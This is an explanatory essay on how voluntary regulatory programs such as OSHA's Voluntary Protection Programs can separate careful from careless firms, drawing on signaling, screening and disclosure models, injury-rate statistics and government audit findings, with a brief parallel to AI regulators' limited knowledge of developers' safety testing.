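# Voluntary Regulatory Programs That Separate Careful from Careless Firms

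## Why regulators want careful firms to identify themselves

In a voluntary regulatory program, a government agency rewards firms for taking steps that the law leaves optional, such as running a fuller safety system than the rules require or reporting their own violations. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, has run such a program since 1982, and environmental, aviation and customs agencies have run others. These agencies hope that members will become safer, but they also hope to learn which firms were already safe, because they have too few inspectors to find out for themselves.

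OSHA was responsible for about 8.6 million worksites and more than 112.5 million workers in 2009, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) counts 39,323 federal inspections in fiscal year 2007, excluding those in the roughly half of states that do their own enforcement. An earlier GAO review, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2004), counts almost 96,000 federal and state inspections in 2002, when there were 7 million worksites. Spread evenly, that is one inspection per site every 73 years. In its 2026 report, the union federation AFL-CIO counted 5.0 OSHA inspectors per million workers, the lowest number in at least 45 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*.

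OSHA gives priority to deaths, complaints and referrals, and these unscheduled inspections made up 41 percent of the federal total in 2007. Many of the rest go to sites that report high injury rates. This is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, but the agency learns mostly about places where something has already gone wrong. It knows very little about sites with no complaints and low reported injury rates.

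### Hidden type and hidden effort

Outsiders can observe only a little of a firm's safety effort, which is what it spends and does to prevent harm. An inspector will notice a missing guardrail, but has no good way to tell on a single visit whether supervisors stop the line when a sensor fails, whether maintenance slips in busy months, or whether anyone reads near-miss reports. Economists call this the problem of hidden effort.

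Even before any regulator acts, firms also differ in how much good safety practice costs them and how much they value it. Some can do it cheaply because they have experienced engineers and modern equipment, or value it because they have a brand to lose or owners who care. Others, such as a contractor with thin margins that expects to be out of business in three years, find it expensive and don't value it. In simple models, a firm is either careful or careless, and its type is hidden if the firm knows it and the regulator doesn't. Real firms lie along a range, and one company can own both a careful plant and a careless one.

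If all firms were alike and only their effort were hidden, the agency could give them an incentive to behave well by inspecting at random and fining heavily. When the agency also can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it wastes some of those inspections on firms that would have behaved well anyway, while some careless firms go unvisited. Asking each firm which kind it is wouldn't help, because a careless firm would also claim to be careful. The claim is informative only if something makes it harder for a careless firm to make, and economic models of signaling and screening describe how that can happen.

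Regulators can inspect a worksite closely, but it takes a lot of staff time. Before OSHA admits a site to its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), three to five people usually spend about four days there, interviewing workers, checking injury records and walking through the facility. That is at least twelve staff-days per site, so inspecting all 8.6 million worksites once at that rate would occupy more than 400,000 people for a year.

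### Why accident counts are a weak substitute

Regulators could instead ignore effort and judge firms by results. The usual measure in the United States is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. An injury is recordable if, for example, it needs treatment beyond first aid or keeps the worker off the job. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 1 means about one recordable injury or illness per 100 full-time workers per year.

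A single firm's recorded injury rate mostly reflects chance. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) treats injuries as rare random events and calculates how far a recorded rate can stray from the true one. One injury in 200,000 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. The paper also compares two larger hypothetical companies, one with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours (a rate of 1.4) and one with 24 in 6 million hours (a rate of 0.8). The second looks almost twice as safe, but the plausible ranges for their true rates, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap too much to show which company is safer. A company would need about 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 people, to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place.

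By the same arithmetic, a regulator should infer little from a clean record. A 100-worker firm with a true rate of 1 has a 37 percent chance of getting through a year without a recordable injury, and a firm twice as dangerous has a 14 percent chance. An agency that initially considered the two equally likely should, after one clean year, be about 73 percent confident that it is dealing with the safer firm. A clean record is much weaker evidence about the risk of disasters. Suppose that a carefully run refinery has a major explosion once in 1,000 years and a carelessly run one once in 200. The chance of ten years without an explosion is 99 percent at the first and 95 percent at the second, so such a record should raise the agency's confidence that the refinery is carefully run from 50 percent to only 51.

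Minor injuries are also a poor proxy for major ones. Hallowell and colleagues examined monthly records from ten construction companies and found no association between recordable injury rates and deaths. I would not rely on this result alone, because ten companies have few deaths among them, and a test on so few deaths could easily miss a real link.

The history of BP's Texas City refinery supports the same conclusion, though. A disaster there in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. CBS News reported that an independent panel found BP had considerably reduced its personal injury rates before the disaster and had "mistakenly interpreted" the improvement as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, and a company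 can neglect it for years while its workers suffer fewer cuts and falls.

Employers also keep their own injury logs, though 83 percent are generally exempt because they are too small or belong to industries with historically low injury rates. Each year OSHA audits the logs of about 250 of the roughly 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries, about two years after the injuries occur, and GAO found that auditors interviewed workers in only about half of the audits. Workers may not report injuries for fear of losing their jobs or a bonus tied to a low injury rate, and employers may not record them for fear of higher insurance costs or losing a contract. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners in GAO's survey said they had been pressured to undertreat an injury so that it would not have to be recorded.

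A consulting firm that analyzed OSHA's audits for 2003 to 2005 found employers' injury logs more than 90 percent accurate. But the auditors worked mainly from files that the employer supplied, so they would have missed any injury that was not in those files. The trade article *GAO pressure on occ health to underreport* describes research in Michigan by Kenneth Rosenman of Michigan State University, who found that the national reporting system missed about two-thirds of work injuries and illnesses. Both findings can be true if employers copy their files into the logs accurately but the files are badly incomplete.

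A voluntary program can make underreporting worse. If firms need a low recorded injury rate to join, managers have one more reason to discourage reports, and some workers at VPP sites told GAO that their managers did so. Recording every injury is part of being careful, but a firm that does it will look worse than a similar firm that doesn't. Underreporting also doesn't average out over a program with hundreds of thousands of workers the way random noise does.

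### What programs offer and what they ask

Voluntary programs differ a good deal, but they draw on a short list of rewards:

- **Fewer inspections.** OSHA exempts VPP members from routine inspections, though it still investigates deaths, serious injuries and complaints.
- **Flexible rules.** Under Project XL, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let firms replace some requirements with a plan of their own.
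- **Lower penalties.** The EPA's Audit Policy reduces fines for violations that a firm finds, reports and corrects.
- **Faster service.** Customs agencies examine less of the cargo of "trusted traders" and clear it sooner.
- **Public recognition.** Members can show customers, workers and insurers that an agency has approved of them.

Some agencies also offer free advice. OSHA pays for confidential consultations at small firms in hazardous industries, and state governments made almost 29,000 consultation visits in 2003.

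In return, agencies ask for things they can check more easily than effort. OSHA's voluntary programs often require a safety and health management program. GAO lists its elements as committed managers and involved employees, a thorough analysis of the site's hazards, procedures for controlling them, and training. To qualify for VPP, a site must have had this program running for at least a year, with no open enforcement action, no willful violation in the previous three years, and injury rates below its industry's average. It must also report on itself annually and admit reviewers. Other programs ask a firm to disclose a violation, share data, or let a third party verify its practices.

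When an agency waives inspections as a reward for members, it gives up chances to catch careless ones. It also needs staff to recruit and review members. The share of OSHA's budget spent on voluntary efforts grew from about 20 percent in fiscal year 1996 to about 28 percent in 2003.

### Selection effect and program effect

Agencies usually defend such programs by pointing out that members are safer than other firms. OSHA officials told GAO that the best measure of VPP's performance was its members' injury rates, which were about 50 percent below their industries' averages. GAO objected that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the program.

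The objection matters because participants can be safer than other firms for two reasons: they were already safer before they joined (the selection effect), or joining made them safer (the program effect). An invented industry shows how much these effects can differ. It has 1,000 sites with 100 workers each. In a typical year, 2 workers are injured at each of the 200 careful sites and an average of 4.5 at each of the other 800, so the industry average is 4 per site. One program could attract all the careful sites and change nothing about them. Another could attract 200 of the careless sites and teach them enough to prevent one injury a year at each.

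| | Careful sites join | Careless sites join |
|---|---|---|
| Members' injury rate before joining | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Members' injury rate after joining | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Industry average afterwards | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Members compared with the average | 50% below | 8% below |
| Injuries prevented per year | 0 | 200 |

The program that prevented 200 injuries a year has members who look barely better than average, while the program with the impressive statistic prevented none.

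Comparing members with their own past is better, but chance can distort that comparison too. Suppose the agency in this industry admits any site with two or fewer injuries in the past year. About 135 careful sites would qualify, along with about 139 careless ones that were simply lucky. The members' average injury rate would be about 1.4 in the year before admission and about 3.3 in the year after, even if nobody behaved any differently, so the program would seem to have made its members more dangerous. An agency that recruits firms after an unusually bad year instead sees an improvement that would have happened without the program. Longer records and site visits reduce the problem. To remove it, researchers need to compare members with firms that stayed out but had similar records before the members joined and, preferably, a similar wish to join.

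A voluntary program can be useful even if it only identifies careful firms and doesn't make them any safer. The agency can take inspectors it would have sent to the 200 careful sites and send them to the 800 others, where more than twice as many people get hurt. Any benefit would then appear among firms that never joined, so a study of members alone would miss it. But this works only if the program sorts firms correctly and the agency makes the extra visits.

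AI regulators now face a similar gap in knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that developers know what safety problems arose while they were building a model and how it did on internal tests, but much of this information never leaves the company. It adds that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. A government that wants to know which developers are careful therefore depends heavily on what the developers choose to tell it.

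## How a voluntary program can separate careful from careless firms

Economists developed models of signaling and screening in the 1970s to study job applicants and insurance customers, but the same reasoning applies to careful and careless firms.

### Signaling and screening

In signaling, someone with private information takes a costly step that shows their type. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) describes an employer who can't tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring, and who pays people what they seem likely to produce. Unproductive applicants produce 1 and productive ones produce 2. Education teaches them nothing useful, but productive applicants find it easier. Each unit of education costs productive applicants 0.5 in money and effort, and costs unproductive ones 1.

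Suppose the employer believes that applicants with at least 1.5 units of education are productive and that nobody else is. Meeting the requirement raises an applicant's pay from 1 to 2. Productive applicants get the education because it costs them 0.75, less than the raise of 1, while unproductive applicants don't because it would cost them 1.5. The employer's belief is therefore correct, so it persists. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works equally well. This result is called separation because the two types make different choices.

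A signal can separate types only if it is less burdensome for the better type. If education were equally burdensome for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Even a difference may not be enough. Spence points out that if education came only in lumps of one or three units, one would be too easy to distinguish anybody and three would be too burdensome for anybody to want. A regulator that can offer only a trivial program or an extremely demanding one has the same problem.

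The alternative to separation is pooling, in which both types make the same choice. Sometimes nobody gets any education, but everybody may also get some, because the employer assumes that anyone without it is unproductive. If half the applicants are productive and everyone meets the requirement, the employer pays everyone 1.5, and would pay 1 to anyone who dropped out. A universal requirement of up to half a unit of education can therefore persist, though the employer can't use it to tell the two types apart. A safety certificate that every firm in an industry holds may be useless for the same reason, even though no firm is willing to give it up.

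In screening, the side that lacks information about the other designs the terms so that different types choose differently. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, studied insurers who know that some customers are riskier but not which ones. The insurers can sort them by offering full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. High-risk customers expect to need the cover, so they choose the expensive policy.

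This sorting hurts the low-risk customers. Take two drivers with $100,000 each who would lose $75,000 in an accident. One has a 25 percent chance of an accident and the other 50 percent, and both dislike risk (the calculation assumes that the value they get from money grows with its square root). Insurers that only break even will sell the high-risk driver full cover for $37,500. They can charge the low-risk driver half as much per dollar of cover, but can offer only about $14,600 of cover at that rate, because the high-risk driver would switch to the cheaper policy if it covered more. The low-risk driver would therefore bear most of the loss from an accident, with no benefit to the high-risk driver.

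Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that competition can make such sorting unstable. With these numbers, if fewer than about 19 percent of drivers were high-risk, low-risk drivers would rather share a policy with them than accept so little cover, and a rival insurer could profit by offering one. But the shared policy wouldn't last either, because another insurer could attract the low-risk drivers with slightly less cover at a lower price. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later showed that a stable outcome always exists if insurers and customers can choose what to disclose. In that outcome, both types share a policy and high-risk drivers get extra cover. A government agency usually doesn't face rival programs, but private certifiers do.

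### A program in numbers

A voluntary program can involve both signaling, where a firm builds an elaborate safety system before anyone asks for it, and screening, where an agency publishes its terms and waits to see which firms accept. In either case, the program separates careful firms from careless ones only if joining is worthwhile for the careful firms but not for the careless ones.

Suppose qualifying for a program costs a careful firm $2 million, because it already does most of what the agency asks, and a careless firm $8 million, because it has to start from scratch. If the reward for joining is worth the same to both, the agency can determine which firms join by setting the size of the reward.

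| Reward ($ millions) | Careful firm's net gain from joining | Careless firm's net gain from joining | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −7 | Neither |
| 5 | 3 | −3 | Careful firm only |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | Both |

Any reward between $2 million and $8 million separates careful firms from careless ones. Choosing a reward is harder in practice, because the agency doesn't know the firms' costs and real firms don't come in two types. A reward of $5 million would attract every firm that can qualify for less than that, including some fairly careless ones that happen to have modern equipment.

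An agency offering a $10 million reward could restore separation by doubling its requirements. Qualifying would then cost the careful firm $4 million and the careless firm $16 million, so only the careful firm would join. But the careful firm would spend $2 million more than before. Spence found the same waste in education, where raising the requirement from 1.1 units to 1.9 costs productive applicants more without sorting applicants any better. Safety requirements may at least prevent some injuries, whereas education in Spence's example has no comparable benefit.

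For the same reason, pooling can be useful. If a careless firm really spends $8 million on safety to collect a $10 million reward, its workers are better off, even though the agency can no longer tell which members were careful to begin with. The $5 million reward identifies the careful firm but leaves the careless one as dangerous as before. An agency that wants a large program effect may therefore have to give up some of the selection effect, and it should decide which effect it wants before setting the reward.

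Public recognition makes the calculation more complicated because its value depends on who else has joined. Suppose that membership is worth $10 million to a firm if customers believe that all members are careful, $5 million if they believe that half are, and so on in proportion. Careless firms will join until membership is worth only the $8 million that it costs them, which happens when 80 percent of members are careful. A program with 100 careful members would attract 25 careless ones. Economists call this outcome semi-separating. It depends on customers having a fairly accurate idea of who the members are, and a firm's customers may not think about this until there is an accident.

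The agency also has to make sure that the difference in cost reflects the right kind of care. Spence observes that education can be a signal for one kind of job and not for another, since the people who find it easy may be good at only one of them. Likewise, a program that requires written procedures and tidy records will cost well-organized firms little, whether or not they control their most serious hazards.

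### When careless firms can fake compliance

So far the careless firm has had to meet the requirements honestly or stay out. It may have a cheaper choice. Suppose that it can fake compliance for $3 million, by writing procedures that nobody follows and coaching employees for the reviewers' visit, and that it must pay a penalty of $10 million if the agency finds out. With a reward of $5 million, its expected gain from faking is

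5 − 3 − 10*p*,

where *p* is the chance of detection. Faking pays unless *p* exceeds 20 percent.

This assumes that the firm keeps the reward even if the agency catches it cheating. If it loses the reward as well, a chance of detection just over 13 percent is enough to deter it. If losing the reward is the only penalty, the chance has to be more than 40 percent. An agency that can expel cheats but not fine them therefore has to be much better at finding them.

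Faking also limits how large a reward the program can offer. The careless firm will join by whichever route is cheaper, so joining costs it the lesser of $8 million and 3 + 10*p* million dollars, where *p* is the chance that the agency detects a faker. If the agency never detects fakers, only a reward between $2 million and $3 million will separate the firms. The upper limit rises to $5 million at a detection chance of 20 percent, and at 50 percent it reaches $8 million, the limit if faking were impossible. An agency that raises the reward without adding reviewers should therefore expect more cheating.

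Ordinary inspections are too rare to provide detection chances this high. At the 2002 average of one inspection every 73 years, an American workplace has about a 1.4 percent chance of being inspected in a given year. Even if the inspector always recognized fake compliance, the penalty would have to be about $146 million, rather than $10 million, to make up for such a low chance. A program needs its own checks, such as OSHA's visits to VPP applicants, and must repeat them because a firm can let its safety effort lapse after the reviewers leave.

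### Why inspection relief attracts the wrong firms

So far the reward has been worth the same to both firms. That is roughly true of cash or faster service, but not of fewer inspections, which many agencies prefer to offer because they cost nothing. An inspection takes up time and interrupts work at either firm, but the careless firm may also face fines and orders to make expensive repairs. The worse a firm's violations are, the more it will value fewer inspections.

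Suppose relief from inspections is worth $3 million to the careful firm and $10 million to the careless one. At the original costs of $2 million and $8 million, both firms join and comply, and the careful firm gains $1 million while the careless firm gains $2 million. If the careless firm can fake compliance, it gains even more, and the relief from inspections makes the faking harder to detect.

The agency could offer less relief. If it waived 70 percent of inspections, and the value of the relief fell in proportion, the offer would be worth $2.1 million to the careful firm and $7 million to the careless one, and only the careful firm would join. But this works only if the agency waives between about 67 and 80 percent of inspections. An agency that can only guess at firms' costs is unlikely to hit such a narrow range.

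If violators value relief even more highly, no such range exists. Suppose full relief is worth $15 million to the careless firm. An offer to waive 60 percent of inspections is worth $9 million to it and only $1.8 million to the careful firm, so the careless firm joins alone. This is adverse selection, in which a program attracts mainly the firms it was meant to keep out. In this example, qualifying costs the careless firm four times as much as it costs the careful firm, so relief can separate the two only if it is worth less than four times as much to the careless firm as to the careful one.

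A regulator can reduce the problem by inspecting firms thoroughly before granting any relief, which makes it harder for careless firms to join, and by continuing to investigate accidents and complaints, which makes membership less valuable to them. It can also base relief on a firm's past inspections rather than on its decision to apply. Reduced fines for self-reporting also favor violators, since only they have fines to reduce, but in that case the agency wants violators to come forward.

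### When silence gives a firm away

Signaling relies on differences in cost. A regulator doesn't always need them, because under some conditions firms will reveal what they know for fear of what others would infer from their silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller states that there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty.

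Suppose that five firms have each tested their own plants and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. If they all keep quiet, the regulator will assume that each is average, a 3. The firms with 4 and 5 would rather publish their results. Once they do, the average of the silent firms is 2, so the firm with 3 publishes too. The average then falls to 1.5, which underrates the firm with 2, so it publishes as well. Only the worst firm stays silent, and the regulator can infer its score. Economists call this process unraveling. Grossman shows that unraveling doesn't depend on competition, since buyers can apply the same reasoning to a single seller. A regulator can therefore apply it to an industry with only one firm.

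*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for "games of persuasion", in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision maker. It can withhold facts but can't misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect that the firm has withheld something, the regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever is missing is very unfavorable. The firm's best response is then to disclose everything.

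These conditions are hard to meet because the firm's statements have to be checkable, and much of what firms say about safety isn't. "We put safety first" is like the claim in Grossman's example of a doctor who says they are the best ulcer specialist in the world, which nobody can verify because nobody can say exactly what it means.

Grossman argues that a warranty can replace disclosure when a seller can't prove quality. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but they can tell when it breaks down, and they suspect a seller who won't guarantee it against breakdowns. The equivalent for a dangerous plant would be a promise to pay for accidents. Of the two refineries in the first section, one has a major explosion once in 1,000 years and the other once in 200. A promise to pay $1 billion after an explosion costs the careful refinery $1 million in an average year and the careless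 one $5 million, so a yearly reward between those amounts would attract only the careful one. But if the careless refinery has only $100 million to lose before it goes bankrupt, the promise costs it just $500,000 a year, and the same reward would attract it too. A regulator could require insurance, but then the insurer would have to tell the two refineries apart.

Unraveling depends on everybody knowing that the firm has evidence, which is probably the condition that fails most often in regulation. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unraveling stops if outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or has no news. Some firms have nothing to report, so the regulator can't assume the worst of every silent firm, and firms with bad results can hide among those with none.

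The number of firms that can hide a bad score depends on how many firms have not tested themselves. Suppose that true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that half of all firms have tested themselves. In equilibrium, the regulator values a silent firm at about 41, and every tested firm with a score below 41 stays silent. About 29 percent of silent firms are then hiding a low score. If 90 percent of firms have tested themselves, those with scores below 24 hide them, and even at 99 percent, those below 9 do. Wider testing therefore helps, but the worst firms, which the regulator most wants to find, can still hide when only a few firms are untested.

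Dye's argument also suggests why a careless firm might avoid testing. If it doesn't look for hazards, it has no findings to hide, and the regulator will treat it better than a firm that looked, found a serious problem and reported it. The regulator can require certain tests, or require firms to register tests before running them, so that it can again hold a firm's silence about the results against it.

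Unraveling also stops if disclosure is expensive, as Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) note in *Label Confusion* when reviewing earlier research. If publishing a result costs a firm the equivalent of 10 points on the same scale, every firm below 20 will keep quiet, because the regulator values silent firms at 10 and publishing would gain them less than 10 points. For hazard evidence, the cost may be mainly legal, since injured people can use the evidence in court. A promise not to punish firms for what they disclose would lower that cost and draw out more evidence, but it wouldn't affect firms that can plausibly say they have none.

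### Why careful firms may stay out

Joining a program reveals that a firm can meet demanding standards cheaply, which the firm may not want the regulator to know. Economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell describe two options for a company with low compliance costs in 3BL Media's *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are “Green?”* It can blend in with its industry and hope for lenient treatment if new rules arrive. Or it can regulate itself strictly, which makes new rules less likely but makes it a target for tough enforcement if they come anyway. In the example above, a careful firm gains $3 million from a reward of $5 million. If joining also exposed it to $4 million in costs from stricter rules, it would stay out.

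Other firms go beyond the law because they want stricter rules. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) models two competing firms and a government that doesn't know how much a cleaner technology would cost. One firm can use it more cheaply than its rival. By adopting it early, that firm can persuade the government that the technology is affordable, and the government then requires both firms to use it. The requirement raises both firms' costs, but the rival's rise more.

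Four conditions have to hold for this to happen. The efficient firm must gain from regulation despite the expense. Regulation must be good for society if the technology is cheap and bad if it is expensive. The government must be doubtful enough at the start that it would not regulate without new information. Finally, the firm must care enough about future profits to bear the cost of going first.

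Denicolò finds that how well the signal works depends on how much the firm cares about the future. If the firm cares little, it never adopts the technology early, and the government learns nothing. If it cares somewhat more, it adopts early only when the technology is cheap, and the government can rely on the signal. If it cares a great deal, it will sometimes adopt even when the technology is expensive, to bring on the rules. Suppose the government initially sees a 30 percent chance that the technology is cheap and will regulate only if the chance is above 50 percent. In the semi-separating outcome, a firm facing the high cost adopts the technology 43 percent of the time. A government that sees the firm adopt then puts the chance that the technology is cheap at exactly 50 percent. This leaves it unsure what to do, and it will sometimes impose rules that do more harm than good.

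Two cases seem to fit. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California to base its fuel standards on it. Arco supported the state's 1992 rules, although the industry's trade association strongly opposed them, and the industry became more concentrated afterwards. The chemical company DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, broke with other makers and lobbied for tighter limits on them. Neither history proves that the company was signaling, and both companies may have been right about what the rules should be. But a regulator should notice when a firm that volunteers for higher standards would profit if others had to meet them. The regulator mainly learns from such a firm how much compliance costs, which is useful but doesn't show that the firm is careful in ways nobody can see.

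### Doubtful labels

Careful firms will also stay out if membership doesn't impress anyone. Harbaugh and colleagues study labels for environmentally friendly products, whose standards buyers often don't know. A buyer who sees a label must judge whether the product is good or the standard is low. Suppose product quality and the standard could each be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. Before seeing a label, buyers estimate the quality at 50. If they know the standard, a label raises their estimate to 75 on average. If they don't, their estimate rises only to 67, because they also conclude that the standard is probably lower than they had thought.

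Uncertainty about a label's standard does the most harm to good firms with bad reputations. Suppose buyers expect a firm's quality to be about 20 because high scores are rare in its industry. By the same method, a label with a known standard would raise their estimate to 60 on average, but one with an unknown standard would raise it only to 33. Buyers reason that a standard can't be very demanding if a firm like that can meet it. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he didn't want to join any club that would accept him as a member. It discourages the firms that most need a way to prove themselves, such as a careful operator in an industry known for accidents.

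When buyers don't know which standards are hard, a label is less informative if there are more schemes, because any label proves only that a firm has met the easiest standard. A choice of standards helps firms of different quality show how good they are only if buyers can tell the standards apart by difficulty. In the example where quality and standards could be anything from 0 to 100, a label raises the buyer's estimate to 67 if there is one scheme, to 58 if there are four, and to 54 if there are ten. Harbaugh and colleagues counted 363 environmental labeling schemes on one tracking website.

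Firms also judge a label by who else carries it. In the model, firms with poor reputations want the same label as reputable ones, and reputable firms want to avoid labels that disreputable firms carry. *Choosing the Right Eco-Label for Your Product*, by Delmas and Nairn-Birch, describes a similar case from 2009, when the cleaning products company Ecover boycotted the European Union's Eco-label, saying that lax standards had let in subpar performers. An agency starting a program therefore has good reason to recruit respected firms first, though it may have to offer them something extra, because they could otherwise wait to see who joins.

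These results depend on buyers being unable to find out what a label means. Harbaugh and colleagues think their model fits consumer goods best, because companies that buy materials from one another have strong reasons to learn the standards. In *But What Does it Mean?*, Heyes, Kapur and colleagues (2018) let consumers spend effort learning what labels mean, and found that the effects on prices and the environment become complex. A regulator knows its own admission standard, but it can face the same confusion if it relies on third-party verification and doesn't know how strict each verifier is. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest publicizing a single label that buyers come to expect, which helps even if buyers remain unsure exactly how demanding it is. Governments are well placed to do this, and can also require firms to disclose whether they meet a particular standard.

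Customer doubt does the most damage in a program that also offers inspection relief. Suppose recognition is worth $3 million to any member, and modest relief is worth $1 million to a careful firm and $4 million to a careless one. Qualifying costs the careful firm $2 million. Faking compliance costs the careless firm an expected $4 million, which is the $3 million from the earlier example plus a 10 percent chance of a $10 million penalty. Both firms join. If customers then doubt the program and recognition falls to $0.5 million, the careful firm leaves because it would lose $0.5 million by staying. The careless firm still gains $0.5 million by staying, because the relief is worth more to it.

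## OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

VPP members can fly a special flag and are exempt from routine inspections. Since careless sites gain most from the exemption, the program's value depends on how well OSHA screens applicants and how soon it notices when safety at a member site declines.

### How a site gets in

VPP has three levels, which GAO described in its 2009 audit:

| Level | Intended for | How often OSHA reviews the site | Longest stay |
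|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Sites with exemplary safety systems | Every 3 to 5 years | No limit |
| Merit | Sites with good systems that could reach Star | Every 18 to 24 months | Usually 3 years |
| Star Demonstration | Sites whose systems differ from the VPP model, such as temporary construction projects | Every 12 to 18 months | 5 years |

Nearly every member is a Star site. Outside construction, OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2021 Injury and Illness Rates* counts 1,224 Star sites and four Merit sites.

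Each site must run a safety and health program, which OSHA divided until 2026 into the four elements described earlier, from committed management to training. Much of the program produces records, such as a log of known hazards or a maintenance schedule, that a well-run site would have anyway.

The site must also pass a test based on two rates, one for all recordable injuries and illnesses and one for those serious enough to keep someone off work, restrict their duties or move them to another job. Under OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), the site's three-year average for each rate must be below the industry average for at least one of the last three years. If the industry has been getting safer, a site can pass by comparing itself with an older, higher average. Eligible small sites can also average the best three of their last four years.

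Whether a small site passes depends heavily on luck. In an industry that averages three recordable injuries a year per 100 workers, a 100-worker site passes if it records fewer than nine injuries in three years. A site with average risk has a 46 percent chance of doing so, and a site half as dangerous has a 96 percent chance. If the average site can discard the worst of four years, its chance rises to 72 percent.

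OSHA therefore needs the on-site review to catch sites that were just lucky. The reviewers recalculate the injury rates and check first-aid and accident reports for injuries missing from the log. They also choose workers to interview in private. If the site has a union, OSHA won't accept an application unless the union signs it or states that it doesn't object. A careless employer would find it much harder to coach a whole workforce than to write procedures.

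VPP's reviewers schedule their visits and don't issue fines. If they find hazards, the site has up to 90 days to fix them, provided it protects workers in the meantime. The reviewers refer the matter to the head of OSHA for possible enforcement only if managers repeatedly refuse. An applicant that fails therefore loses little beyond what it spent on preparing. With such weak penalties, an agency has to catch a large share of cheats to deter them, but nobody has measured what share VPP's reviewers catch.

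Some of the reviewers are volunteers from other member firms, whom OSHA trains and calls special government employees. They know from experience how a good safety system works, and they save OSHA staff time. Their employers also have a reason to keep careless sites out, because a scandal at one member would devalue every member's flag. But a volunteer may go easy on a site whose employees could one day review the volunteer's own workplace.

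### Growth under regional targets

In 2003 OSHA announced plans to add many more worksites to VPP and gave each of its ten regions a yearly target for new members. From fiscal year 2003 to 2008 the regions approved 1,108 sites, short of their combined target of 1,381. VPP, including its state-run versions, grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, when it covered more than 885,000 workers. The new members included many post offices and seven of OSHA's own offices. The share of sites with fewer than 100 workers rose from 28 to 39 percent, which made the injury-rate test less informative.

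A target for new members gives regional staff a reason to approve doubtful applicants and takes up time they could spend checking existing members. The regions together missed the target every year, which suggests they weren't approving everyone who asked. But they were also short of staff, and several regional administrators told GAO they would struggle to expand the program further with the resources they had. Between 2000 and 2006, OSHA gave almost 10 percent of sites an abbreviated review, under a pilot that let two regions examine only one or two of the four elements. It later dropped the practice because the elements depend on one another.

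### What happens after a death or a bad year

OSHA still has to notice when sites it admitted as careful become careless. GAO checked whether it did by reading the files of a random sample of 184 Star sites in the federal program. GAO also examined OSHA's records on every member site known to have had a death between January 2003 and August 2008, and spoke to officials in all ten regions.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found 30 VPP sites where a total of 32 workers had died. After a death, enforcement staff must inspect the site, and the region's VPP staff must then review its safety system and decide whether it should stay in the program. The VPP files contained no record of these reviews. GAO established from inspection records and interviews that 17 of the 30 sites had stayed in the program until their next scheduled review, five had received one-year conditional status and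 five had withdrawn. VPP staff had not yet reviewed the other three because investigations were still open. One of the 17 had three separate deaths in five years. Another site kept its Star status after receiving ten violations related to a death, including seven serious violations and one for discrepancies in its injury logs.

The 32 deaths amount to roughly one a year per 100,000 workers, compared with four or five nationally. That is not in itself a bad record, though the national figure includes dangerous work, such as fishing and logging, that VPP barely covers. Even a very careful site can have a fatal accident. The more serious problem is that OSHA's national office could not tell whether its regions had checked if these accidents were bad luck or signs of a failing safety system.

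OSHA was also slow to act on high injury rates. In 2007, 12 percent of members had at least one three-year rate above their industry's average. One site reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry averaging 2.4. Another site's rate was 7.5 points above its industry's average. That site had exceeded the average in each of the previous four years and was still a Star site.

Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's audit *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found similar problems. It counted 1,834 federal participants in fiscal year 2012 and concluded that 236 (13 percent) did not fully protect their workers. Of these, 157 had injury rates above their industry averages. OSHA had cited the other 79 for serious, willful or repeat violations after a death, a severe injury, a complaint or a referral. Regional staff made or planned follow-up visits to only about a third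 of the 79, and 55 stayed in the program with no change of status.

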